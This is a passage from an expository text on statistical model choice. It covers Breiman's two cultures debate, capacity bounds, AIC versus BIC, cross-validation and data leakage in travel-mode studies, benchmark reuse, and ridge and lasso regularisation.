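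Rudin acknowledges that the argument does not cover problems with little noise, such as recognising objects in images, where large neural networks dominate. Breiman's comparisons partly fit this pattern, because forests barely improved on single trees in predicting diabetes (24.2 against 25.3 per cent error) but did far better on letters and digits. Rudin also counts more models as simple than Breiman did, including decision trees that modern computers have optimised as a whole and models that add up a separate curve for each variable. Such a curve can capture how the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line would fit poorly.

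Rudin's argument is of little help to theory-driven modellers. The simple models are found by searching the data, and no theory of the subject determines their form. If many simple models are accurate, simplicity and accuracy do not show which of them is true.

### The objections of Cox and Efron

The statistician D. R. Cox, commenting in the same issue, objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data. His examples were how an epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease would develop in Britain, and how cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10 per cent would affect American cancer rates. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical approach is sometimes better when the new cases resemble the old, and suggested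 short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely examples.

Breiman agreed about the epidemic and the X-rays. When data are scarce and somebody has to set a policy, he wrote, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. But he disagreed about how typical such cases are. In genetics and astronomy, he argued, researchers had thousands of variables or billions of objects and could not begin with a formal model. He also conceded to Hoadley that an algorithmic model may need new data when the context changes. Collecting new data works for a lender whose customers change gradually, but it does not help a government that is considering a new tax, because nobody has paid it yet.

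In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) sides with Cox. Testing on held-out data assumes that the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter. Kass finds this appropriate in many technological, business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where researchers trust a result because it holds up across different experiments, instruments and even species.

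Brad Efron, another statistician who commented, wrote that if the trade-off between bias and variance still held, methods with more adjustable parameters than data points must owe their success to some hidden form of bias, about which statisticians had little theory. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers easily choose favourable examples and put more effort into tuning the new method. He thought prediction alone was only occasionally enough. A post office can use any program that reads addresses correctly, but the ultimate purpose of most statistical surveys is to identify causes.

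Breiman replied to this last point that the more accurately a model predicts, the more we can trust it about which variables are important. But in the hepatitis data, variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and the forest predicted equally well with either. A doctor therefore cannot tell from accuracy on new patients which of them affects survival, or whether either does.

### What a low error on a sample guarantees

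Mathematicians have worked out when a low error on a sample implies a low error on new cases. Suppose an analyst chooses a classification rule in advance and tries it on n cases. Each case is a hit or a miss, so the observed error rate behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading it can be:

P(|observed error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

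With 1,000 cases, the two error rates differ by less than 4.3 percentage points with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This is true for every data-generating process that meets the i.i.d. assumption. It is also true for every rule, from a straight line to a neural network with millions of weights, because the analyst finishes fitting before using the held-out cases. The inequality is the main mathematical reason for judging models by held-out data.

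It does not apply to the training error, because the analyst chose the model for its low error on those same cases. Learning theorists use the term empirical risk minimisation for choosing the model with the lowest training error from a given class. If the class contains M models, the chance that at least one has a misleading error rate is up to M times the chance for a single model. With 1,000 cases, the margin grows from 4.3 points for one model to 7.3 for a thousand models and 9.4 for a million. An analyst who tries many models on the same held-out data and reports the best needs a wider margin for the same reason.

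Most classes contain infinitely many models, so theorists count the patterns of labels that a class can produce. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them plus or minus, some model in the class reproduces the labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight boundaries in a plane can shatter three points that do not lie on one line, since they can produce all eight labellings. They cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no straight line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. Their VC dimension is therefore 3.

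For a class of VC dimension h, a bound due to Vapnik holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all the models in the class at once. Leaving out a negligible term, the training error and true error of each model differ by at most

√([h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n)

For straight boundaries and δ = 0.05, the margin is 16 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 2 points with 100,000. The bound covers every model in the class, including the one the analyst picks, so with a large enough sample, the model with the lowest training error is probably close to the best in the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues state the central theorem that a class has this kind of guarantee for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

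The number of parameters is a poor guide to this dimension. For example, a rule with a single parameter a might label x "plus" when sin(ax) is positive and "minus" when it is negative. If the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are labelled minus, plus and minus, setting a = 1011π fits all three. The values of ax are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and the sine is negative just above an odd multiple of π and positive just above an even one.

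The same recipe works for any number of the points 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³ and so on, whatever their labels. It sets a to π(1 + Σ10ⁱ), where the sum runs over every point i labelled minus. This one-parameter family therefore has an infinite VC dimension, and a perfect fit by one of its members is no evidence that the member will predict well. Conversely, writing the slope of a line as the sum of 100 parameters adds no capacity. Prospect theory, with three parameters, is a milder case of a small but very flexible model.

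Structural risk minimisation uses the bound to choose between classes. The analyst orders them from low to high capacity and picks the model with the lowest sum of training error and margin. In the example below, the analyst compares three classes and divides δ = 0.05 equally among them. The training errors are kept the same in both samples to isolate the effect of sample size.

| VC dimension | Training error | Margin (n = 10,000) | Sum (n = 10,000) | Margin (n = 1,000,000) | Sum (n = 1,000,000) |
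|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.272 | 0.009 | 0.209 |
| 20 | 0.120 | 0.128 | 0.248 | 0.016 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.252 | 0.352 | 0.033 | 0.133 |

With 10,000 cases, the analyst chooses the middle class of models, and with a million, the richest class by a narrow margin. As with the U-shaped curve, more data justify a more complex model, but here the analyst doesn't need to know the true coefficients.

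All these results depend on the i.i.d. assumption in two ways. A model has a single true error rate only if new cases come from one fixed distribution, and the observed error rate settles near that value only if the sample consists of independent draws from the same distribution. A survey of ten trips by each of 100 people contains less information than 1,000 unrelated trips, so the real margin is wider than the formula gives. If the new cases come from a different distribution, the formula still limits the error on cases of the old kind but not on the new ones. Cox's examples involve this kind of change in distribution, and a larger sample or a richer class of models does not help with them.

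### Contests on data of the same kind

The data-driven case should be strongest when test cases come from the same source as training cases. In the largest comparison in travel demand, *Comparing hundreds of machine learning and discrete choice models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) ran 6,970 experiments with 105 models from 12 families. They used travel surveys from the United States, London and Singapore, with samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 cases. The models predicted how people travel and, in the American data, the purpose of their trips and how many cars they own. Neural networks were right 57.8 per cent of the time on average, and random forests and boosting (which builds many small models in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones) about 57.0 per cent. The family of logit models that choice theorists use averaged 54.4 per cent and came seventh.

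Sample size affected the theory-driven and data-driven models differently, as we would expect from the bias-variance decomposition. The table gives the accuracy of the standard multinomial logit model and of a neural network with five layers of 200 units.

| Sample size | Multinomial logit | Rank of logit | Neural network | Rank of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 50 | 51.4% | 57 |
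| 10,000 | 55.2% | 67 | 59.4% | 14 |
| 100,000 | 55.8% | 73 | 62.6% | 5 |

The logit model had little to gain from more data, while the network needed at least several thousand cases before its flexibility paid off.

Flexibility does not explain the whole gap. In the London data, the best method (a form of boosting) was right 76.6 per cent of the time and multinomial logit 69.2 per cent. An ordinary logistic regression from a machine-learning package, which is also a linear model, reached 73.4 per cent, closing more than half of the gap. Wang and colleagues used only basic versions of the choice models, so specialists could probably have narrowed the gap. The measure may also have favoured machine learning, because it counts only whether a model's top choice is right. A model that gives every traveller a 55 per cent chance of driving scores the same as one that gives 75 per cent, although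 the two imply very different numbers of bus passengers.

Wang and colleagues stress that context explained more than the type of model. They drew pairs of results at random and tried to predict which had the higher accuracy. Knowing only the model families gave a pseudo-R² of 0.067, where 0 means no better than a coin toss. Adding the data source, the outcome, the sample size and similar facts raised it to 0.43. The gain mainly shows that some data sets are easier to predict than others, not that the choice of model hardly matters. In their statistical model, context cancels out when both results come from the same setting, so the gain must come from pairs from different settings, such as a London result and a Singapore one. Within a given setting, the ranking of models was fairly stable.

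Wang and colleagues' review of 35 earlier studies supports Efron's warning about new methods. No choice model was the sole winner in any of the comparisons they list. The estimated advantage of random forests over choice models was 2.30 in the published results, but 0.37 and not statistically significant in their own experiments. They suspect that researchers or journals prefer results in which machine learning wins.

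Experiments on risky choice allow a fairer test of theory, because psychologists and economists have refined their models of it for decades. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest such experiment up to that time. Without the problems that have ambiguous odds, the data cover 8,931 choice problems, with around 50 choices on each. According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), an unconstrained neural network trained on the full data outperformed all existing psychological theories. Peterson and colleagues also trained networks restricted to the form of a theory, and used them to recover several historical theories and find a new one that was more accurate.

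A later result from the same data supports Rudin. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports a computer search through possible formulas, which rediscovered expected utility theory and prospect theory. One short formula of the prospect-theory type predicted the preferred option with 82.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as the 82.33 per cent for a version of prospect theory in which neural networks learn the curves. The comparison does not include the unconstrained neural network.

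The flexible model had a clearer advantage in predicting strategic choices. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games. In each game, two players choose between two options, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination. A computer generated the games at random, and participants got no feedback between them. The researchers tested every model on games not used to fit it.

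Zhu and colleagues measured the squared error in predicting the share of players who chose each option. Guessing 50 per cent every time gives an error of 0.0875. Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, did worse, at 0.1625. The best theory with fixed parameters had an error of 0.018. It assumes that people think a few steps ahead, make random mistakes, may misjudge how often others make them, and dislike risk. A neural network given only the eight payoffs had an error of 0.0073. With about 39 decisions per game, chance variation in the observed shares contributes roughly 0.004 to any model's error, so a better model could reduce the network's error by only about 0.003.

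The components of the theory were mostly right. When Zhu and colleagues kept its structure but used networks to set its parameters separately for each game, the error fell to 0.0096. The fixed-parameter models had failed mainly because they treated people as equally error-prone in every game, whereas people make more mistakes when a game is harder to work out.

The researchers divided the games at random, so the training and test games came from the same source. The network's advantage is therefore good evidence that it would predict better on new games of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it would do so on games with more options or repeated play. The network had more than 180,000 weights and trained on only about 1,900 games, too few for capacity bounds to give a useful guarantee, so the case for trusting it depends on its error on the test games.

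## Choosing between models, and whether one of them has to be true

A modeller with plenty of data can compare models by their errors on held-out cases. A modeller with little data may compare them on the training data instead, but that favours the most flexible model. Statisticians have calculated the size of this advantage, and they correct for it with a penalty on complexity. How large the penalty should be depends on whether the modeller wants the best predictions or the true equation.

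### Why training error is optimistic

In *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) uses the term optimism for the amount by which training error understates the error on new outcomes. Optimism arises because fitting pulls a model towards the outcomes in the sample, including their noise, so each outcome helps to determine its own prediction.

For least squares, the size of the effect follows in a few steps. If the outcome of case i rises by one unit, the model's prediction for that case rises by some fraction h_i. Noise in the outcome therefore moves the prediction the same way. On average, this makes the squared training error smaller, by 2h_iσ², than the squared error on a fresh outcome at the same input. The fractions h_i add up to p, the number of fitted parameters, so the average over n cases is

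optimism = 2σ²p/n

In the earlier table, the model with five predictors and 25 cases had a training error of 0.80 and a test error of 1.20. The gap of 0.40 equals 2 × 1 × 5/25.

Efron's example uses 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. A two-parameter logistic regression that predicted success from distance got 31 of them wrong, and Efron estimated the optimism at 1.2 percentage points. When he fitted the same equation to 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

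### Two penalties

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) applies this correction to any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes. For a model with d parameters and a maximised log-likelihood of log L,

AIC = −2 log L + 2d

and the modeller picks the model with the lowest value. The first term measures how badly the model fits the training data. On a new sample of the same size, the misfit would be larger by about 2d on average, so adding 2d removes the optimism. Structural risk minimisation also adds a charge for complexity, but that charge is an upper limit on the gap, whereas AIC's is an estimate of its average.

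The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) comes from a different calculation, which Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, outline. A Bayesian compares models by their marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values that the model allows, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) π(θ) dθ

In a large sample, only values of θ close to the best-fitting one contribute much. They lie in a region whose width shrinks like 1/√n in each of the d directions, so the integral is roughly L × n^(−d/2) × a constant. Taking the logarithm, multiplying by −2 and dropping the constant gives

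BIC = −2 log L + d log n

The prior weights π affect only the constant, which matters less as n grows. Each extra parameter divides the marginal likelihood by about 10 with 100 cases and by about 100 with 10,000 cases. The reduction is this large because most of the values the parameter could have taken fit the data badly.

The two criteria can disagree. Suppose that n = 100, so that log n is 4.605.

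| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 | 5 |
| Log-likelihood | −150 | −147 |
| AIC | 300 + 6 = 306 | 294 + 10 = 304 |
| BIC | 300 + 13.8 = 313.8 | 294 + 23.0 = 317.0 |

B has the lower AIC, but A has the lower BIC. B's two extra parameters improve the fit by 6 on this scale. The AIC penalty for them is 4, so B should predict new data slightly better. The BIC penalty is 9.2, which exceeds the improvement by 3.2. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, that difference makes A about five times as probable as B.

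Suppose also that A is a special case of B, and that A is true. B's two extra parameters still improve the fit by chance. In large samples, this improvement exceeds AIC's penalty of 4 about 13.5 per cent of the time, however many cases there are. It exceeds BIC's penalty of 2 log n with probability 1/n, which is 1 per cent with 100 cases and 0.01 per cent with 10,000. BIC is therefore consistent, meaning that the probability of selecting the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided that the true model is among the candidates. AIC is not consistent, because its probability of selecting too large a model does not fall to 0.

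### When no candidate is true, or the true one is too complex

AIC has a different advantage when the truth is more complex than every candidate, because the error of the model it selects approaches the lowest error any candidate could achieve. Ding and colleagues demonstrated both properties with simulated time series of 500 observations. Each candidate predicted the next value from the last k values, with k between 1 and 15. They measured efficiency as the best candidate's excess error (its error beyond the noise) divided by the selected model's excess error, so a perfect selection scores 1.

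| What the next value depends on | Efficiency of AIC | Efficiency of BIC | Average k chosen by AIC | Average k chosen by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last 3 values | 0.78 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 3.01 |
| The last 10 values | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6.99 | 4.02 |
| All earlier values, with fading weights | 0.77 | 0.56 | 9.34 | 5.39 |

BIC did better when the true model was simple, and AIC did better when no candidate was true. With ten values, the true model was among the candidates, but 500 observations were too few to estimate it well. BIC then predicted worse than AIC and was further from the truth. For BIC to do well, the candidates therefore have to include a true model that is simple enough for the sample size.

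Ding and colleagues argue that consistency can matter even if, as many statisticians hold, all models are wrong, because a simple model sometimes stays the best choice over a wide range of sample sizes. Researchers can then treat that model as true. Their example is medical researchers deciding which genes to study in costly experiments. AIC may select several genes whose effects are too small to confirm, and BIC guards against this.

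The guarantee does not extend to prediction in general. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models that fit almost equally well. Because the fits are so close, BIC and similar criteria almost certainly pick the smaller model in large samples, even though the larger one predicts better.

### Yang's theorem

The weak predictor from the first section, with a true coefficient of 0.1, shows why it is hard to devise a criterion that both finds the true model and predicts as well as possible. With 400 cases, leaving the predictor out adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, while including it adds 0.0025. BIC includes an extra predictor only if its estimated coefficient is more than √(log n) standard errors from zero, which is 2.45 here. The true coefficient is two standard errors from zero, so BIC leaves the predictor out in about two samples out of three. AIC's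 threshold is 1.41 standard errors, so it leaves the predictor out in 28 per cent of samples.

With a million cases, BIC would almost never drop a predictor whose coefficient is 0.1. But its threshold for keeping a predictor has risen to 3.7 standard errors, so it drops one with a coefficient of 0.003 in about three-quarters of samples. Leaving that predictor out adds nine times as much prediction error as including it would.

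Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that this problem is general. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error across a range of possible data-generating processes as the sample grows. AIC achieves this rate in regression, but no consistent criterion can. To keep useless predictors out, a consistent criterion needs a threshold that rises with the sample size. Some real effects then always lie just below the threshold, and the ratio of the error from omitting them to the best achievable error grows without limit. Yang also proved that Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their probability instead of choosing one, cannot achieve the minimax rate either. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends the conflict to models that divide a population into an unknown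 number of groups.

Two methods partly get around the theorem. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, combine several models' predictions in a way that allows switching from simple models to complex ones as data accumulate. In some cases, their method selects consistently and its averaged predictions achieve the minimax rate. Ding and colleagues describe a "bridge criterion", which penalises small models heavily and larger ones more lightly. In their simulations, it came close to the better of AIC and BIC each time, with efficiencies of 0.93, 0.67 and 0.76. This does not contradict Yang, because the bridge criterion's guarantee holds for each fixed data-generating process, not for the worst case at each sample size.

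Consistency suits the theory-driven tradition, whose interpretations and policy forecasts depend on having the right equation. Theorists also have some reason to think the right equation is among the candidates, since theory produced them. Efficient prediction suits the data-driven tradition, whose members doubt that any candidate is true. As Ding and colleagues point out, the selected model may have beaten several close competitors only by luck. This can badly mislead someone who wants an explanation, though it does no harm if the aim is prediction.

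### Cross-validation

AIC and BIC need a likelihood and a count of parameters, and for a random forest neither is readily available. Cross-validation needs only predictions. With 100 cases and five folds, it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into five groups, called folds, of 20 cases each.
2. Fit every candidate model to four of the folds (80 cases) and record its errors on the fifth.
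3. Repeat this until each fold has been the test fold once. Every case then has a prediction from a model that was fitted without it.
4. Average the 100 errors for each candidate and select the candidate with the lowest average.
5. Refit the selected model to all 100 cases.

Anything that uses the outcomes, such as picking predictors or tuning a penalty, belongs inside step 2. Otherwise the test fold has already influenced the model.

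Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme form, in which each fold is a single case. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that in large samples this amounts to using AIC, if the modeller scores predictions by their log-likelihood. His argument assumes that the candidate model is true. If it is false, the right correction is generally not the number of parameters, d. Leave-one-out adjusts to this automatically, but AIC does not. AIC's penalty of 2d therefore depends on the model being at least approximately true, even though people often defend AIC on the grounds that no model is true.

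Leave-one-out cross-validation also shares AIC's inconsistency. Shao (1993), in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, proved that cross-validation among linear models is consistent only if the share of cases held out approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows. Leave-one-out fails because a useless predictor adds only about 1/n to the error of a model fitted to nearly all the data, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Holding out more cases makes this added error larger, because fewer cases are left for fitting, and easier to detect, because more are used for testing.

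Ding and colleagues give a formula that makes the comparison exact for linear regression. Averaging over many splits that each hold out v of n cases acts like a penalty of n/(n − v) + 1 per parameter, on a scale where AIC's penalty is 2 and BIC's is log n. With 100 cases, the penalty is 2.01 if one case is held out and 2.25 if 20 are. To match BIC's penalty, a modeller would have to hold out 72 per cent of the cases when n is 100 and 88 per cent when n is 10,000.

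Adding cases to both the fitting and validation sets can make cross-validation less likely to select the correct model. Ding and colleagues compared a correct regression with one that included a useless third predictor. With 20 cases for fitting and 80 for validation, cross-validation selected the correct regression 98.3 per cent of the time. With 220 for fitting and 280 for validation, it did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, because the two regressions predicted almost equally well.

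Shao's condition is less restrictive for data-driven modellers. *Consistency of Cross Validation* (2008) shows that it relaxes when at least one of the competing methods is flexible and learns at the slower rate typical of flexible methods. The fitting and validation parts can then be similar in size. In practice, five or ten folds are common. Breiman and Spector (1992) found in simulations that five folds worked better than leave-one-out for choosing among regression models.

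Modellers also use cross-validation to report how accurate the final model is. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that, for least squares, it really estimates the average error of models that the same method would produce from other training sets of the same size, rather than the error of the final model. If the linear model is correct and its errors are normal, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's own error for a given set of inputs. When a sample happens to produce poor coefficients, the cross-validation score therefore does not tend to be worse. Like bias and variance, this average error is a property of the method, so it is more useful to a researcher comparing methods than to a hospital about to use one particular model.

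The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation error are also too narrow. Cross-validation uses each case for both fitting and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated, which the standard formula ignores. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which estimates the uncertainty by running cross-validation within cross-validation. In many of their examples, its intervals missed the true error about as often as they should.

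### Leakage in travel-mode studies

Cross-validation also assumes that the test cases are independent of the training cases. When they are not, information about the test outcomes can leak into the fitting. In *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers*, Hillel (2020) found that this leakage had distorted the comparison between machine learning and the linear models of choice theory.

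The data were travel diaries, in which people record every trip they make over a day or more. Someone who drives to work in the morning usually drives home in the evening, and members of a household often travel together. Assigning trips to folds at random often puts one of these related trips in the training data and another in the test data. In a six-week diary with ten folds, about 96 per cent of test trips had a matching trip by the same means of transport in the training data. Even in a one-day London diary, the figure was about 68 per cent.

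Hillel repeated two published comparisons, first splitting the trips into folds at random and then keeping all the trips of a household or person in the same fold. The table shows the percentage of trips for which each model predicted the right means of transport.

| Data and method of splitting | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week diary, trips split at random | 67.1% | 87.9% |
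| Six-week diary, households kept together | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| The same, without recorded durations and costs | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| Dutch six-day diary, trips split at random | 57.8% | 91.4% |
| Dutch six-day diary, people kept together | 57.7% | 58.3% |

The random forest lost more than 30 percentage points on the Dutch data, while logistic regression lost almost nothing. Unlike a linear equation, a forest of deep trees can memorise individual trips and match them to their counterparts in the test set. Leakage therefore favours the more flexible model and does not cancel out when models are compared.

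A second problem with the six-week study was that its inputs included the recorded duration and cost of each trip, which depend on the means of transport the traveller chose. For example, a trip that covers a long distance in a short time is unlikely to be a walk. A forecaster would not know these figures in advance, and removing them lowered the accuracy of every model.

A third data set, from London, shows that leakage can also lead researchers to choose a worse model. Hillel tuned a boosting model by cross-validation on two years of data and then tested it on the following year. With trips split at random, cross-validation selected trees up to 13 levels deep and estimated 83.0 per cent accuracy, but the model achieved 74.7 per cent in the test. With trips from the same household kept together, it selected trees of 6 levels and estimated 75.9 per cent, and the model achieved 74.8 per cent.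 The two models were about equally accurate, but the first gave clearly worse probabilities. Logistic regression achieved 73.6 per cent accuracy.

In these corrected tests, the advantage of machine learning shrank from between 20 and 35 points in the first two studies to a few points at most. On the Dutch data, the best method, boosting, beat logistic regression by 3.7 points. All 13 machine-learning studies of full travel diaries that Hillel had identified in a literature review had the same problem, because they split the trips at random. The published review, *A systematic review of machine learning classification methodologies* (Hillel, Bierlaire and colleagues, 2021), covers 73 studies and lists five common flaws likely to bias estimates of performance. These flaws may also explain why Wang and colleagues found that random forests had a much larger advantage in the published literature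 than in their own experiments.

Time-ordered data need similar care. If demand changes slowly, a random split puts most test days between two training days, and a flexible model can estimate each test day from its neighbours. A forecaster has no data from later days, so a realistic test is to fit the model to earlier data and predict later data, as Hillel did with the final London year. Predictive least squares, a criterion that Ding and colleagues describe, fits each candidate model to the data up to one point, predicts the next value, then moves forward one step and repeats, adding up the squared errors. In large samples it behaves like BIC.

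### Reusing a test set

A test set also loses its value when researchers use it to choose the model. Suppose 30 versions of a model are each right 80 per cent of the time, and a researcher tests them all on 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 82.6 per cent on average, although the version that achieves it is no better than the others.

Choosing between versions of a model by their test scores inflates the winner's score, but real versions make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured it by training 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. For each architecture, they tried 30 configurations of hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, such as the learning rate. They then picked one configuration by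 its score on validation data and another by its score on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the score on every task, but often by less than the score varied for other chance reasons, such as how the researchers split the data. The ranking of the models hardly changed when they were all tuned on the test set, but it is still unfair to compare a model tuned that way with one tuned on validation data.

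Evidence from older benchmarks is similar. When researchers built new test sets for two widely used image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on one and 11 to 14 per cent on the other, but the ranking of models held. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses one possible reason why the ranking held, proposed by Arora and Zhang. If researchers can describe a model briefly to an expert who has seen no results from the test set, the model cannot contain much information about that set.

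*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives a less reassuring result for benchmarks that report many scores. If developers see only the best overall score so far, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If they can compare models under any weighting of many separate criteria, it has to grow with the square root of that number in the worst case. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 then requires ten times as many test cases instead of twice as many.

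Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of existing models. They counted how often the attacker came first on the reused test set but not on held-out data. This happened in 95 per cent of trials when the benchmark showed scores on separate tasks, and in 49 per cent when it showed only new overall records. They leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development, without a deliberate attack.

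One remedy is to reveal less about the test results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a procedure for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that pass a benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change passed, and the procedure divides the permitted chance of error among all possible histories of passes and failures. After ten results there are at most 1,024 such histories, and so at most 1,024 possible next versions of the agent. By the earlier calculation for a thousand models, 1,000 test cases would then give a margin of about 7.3 percentage points.

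### Inference after selection

Selection also affects standard errors and confidence intervals, because the usual formulas assume that the analyst chose the equation before seeing the data. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, show that ignoring selection invalidates the results. They also reject the common belief that the problem vanishes in large samples if the selection criterion is consistent.

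Suppose an outcome depends on two predictors with a correlation of 0.9, and that both predictors and the noise have variance 1. An analyst with 400 cases wants to estimate the coefficient of the first predictor. The second has a true coefficient of 0.23, about two standard errors from zero, so BIC drops it in roughly two samples out of three. The estimate for the first predictor then includes part of the second's effect and is too high by 0.9 × 0.23, or about 0.21, on average, while its reported standard error is only 0.05. A 95 per cent confidence interval from the equation BIC selects contains the true coefficient only about 31 per cent of the time. With AIC, which drops the second predictor less often, the figure is about 70 per cent. An analyst who always keeps both predictors gets a wider interval, which contains the true coefficient 95 per cent of the time.

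With enough data, BIC would reliably keep this second predictor. But at every sample size there are weaker effects that it would usually drop even though they are large enough to make the interval unreliable, as in Yang's theorem.

This matters more for theory-driven modellers than for data-driven ones, because the former interpret the coefficients. They avoid the problem if they really did use theory to fix the equation in advance, but not if they found it through the kind of specification search that Leamer criticised. They can test the selected equation fairly on fresh data, and Ding and colleagues conclude that only a well-designed follow-up study can confirm what model selection suggests.

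## How regularisation limits flexibility

Model selection either keeps a predictor or drops it, whereas regularisation can keep it with a smaller coefficient than the one that best fits the sample. More broadly, the term covers anything in the fitting that favours some solutions over others that fit the sample equally well or better. Regularisation adds bias, but it improves prediction when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

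Suppose an unbiased estimate has a sampling variance of 1, so its expected squared error is also 1. Halving the estimate cuts the variance to 0.25 but can introduce bias. If the true value is 1, the average halved estimate is 0.5, which gives a squared bias of 0.25 and lowers the expected squared error to 0.5. If the true value is 3, the squared bias is 2.25 and the expected squared error rises to 2.5. Halving lowers the error only when the true value is within about 1.73 of zero.

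The analyst can also move an estimate towards a target other than zero. If the true value is 3 and the analyst moves the estimate halfway towards 2, the error is 0.5 again. Whether this helps depends on how far the target is from the truth, compared with the noise in the estimate.

If a coefficient has true value θ and its estimate has sampling variance v, the best multiplier for shrinking the estimate is θ²/(θ² + v). This is 0.2 for the weak predictor in the first section (θ = 0.1, and v = 0.04 with 25 cases). Multiplying the estimate by 0.2 adds 0.008 to the expected squared error, compared with 0.01 for dropping the predictor and 0.04 for including it in full. But the formula requires the true coefficient, which the forecaster doesn't know.

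### Ridge and lasso

The two best-known penalties add a charge for large coefficients to the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total squared error on the training data:

ridge: minimise RSS + λ Σ β_j²

lasso: minimise RSS + λ Σ |β_j|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Analysts usually put all predictors on the same scale first, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units. Ridge has an exact solution,

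β̂ = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y

where X holds the inputs, with one row per case and one column per predictor, y holds the outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. With more predictors than cases, least squares has no unique solution, but ridge has one for any positive λ.

Ridge shrinks some combinations of coefficients much more than others. Suppose that 100 cases have two predictors, each with variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. The predictors mostly rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. The eigenvalues of X′X measure this variation and are 190 for the sum and 10 for the difference. Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, give the general rule that ridge multiplies the coefficient along a direction with eigenvalue d by d/(d + λ). With λ = 10, the multiplier is 0.95 for the sum and 0.5 for the difference. Ridge therefore shrinks most where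 least squares is least reliable, because the variance of the least-squares estimate along each direction is σ²/d.

Whether this helps depends on the true coefficients. With a noise variance of 1, least squares adds 0.020 to the expected squared error in this example. If both true coefficients are 0.5, ridge lowers the added error to 0.014. If they are 0.5 and −0.5, ridge raises it to 0.024, because all the signal lies along the direction of low variation. Kim and Oh prove that when an estimator already shrinks such a signal too much, the best adjustment to the penalty can be negative, which enlarges the coefficients.

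The lasso can make a coefficient exactly zero. Suppose a single coefficient β has a least-squares estimate of 0.4, and the lasso minimises (0.4 − β)² + |β|. Increasing β from zero to a tiny positive value b reduces the squared error by about 0.8b but increases the penalty by b, so β stays at zero. A ridge penalty, β², would increase by only b², which is less than 0.8b when b is tiny, so β would move away from zero.

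In this one-coefficient problem with λ = 1, the lasso moves each estimate 0.5 closer to zero, stopping at zero, while ridge halves it. Estimates of 0.4 and 5 become 0 and 4.5 under the lasso, and 0.2 and 2.5 under ridge. The lasso therefore suits problems with a few large effects among many irrelevant variables, and ridge suits those with many small effects.

### The effective number of parameters

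A penalty makes the parameter count a poor measure of flexibility. In least squares, the fractions h_i, by which predictions follow their own outcomes, add up to the parameter count p. The same sum for a regularised model is its effective number of parameters. For ridge it equals

Σ d_j / (d_j + λ)

with one term for each direction. The model with two correlated predictors has an effective number of 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45. The earlier formula for optimism still holds with this number in place of p, which gives 2σ² × 1.45/n instead of 2σ² × 2/n. As λ rises from zero, the effective number falls smoothly from the full count towards zero.

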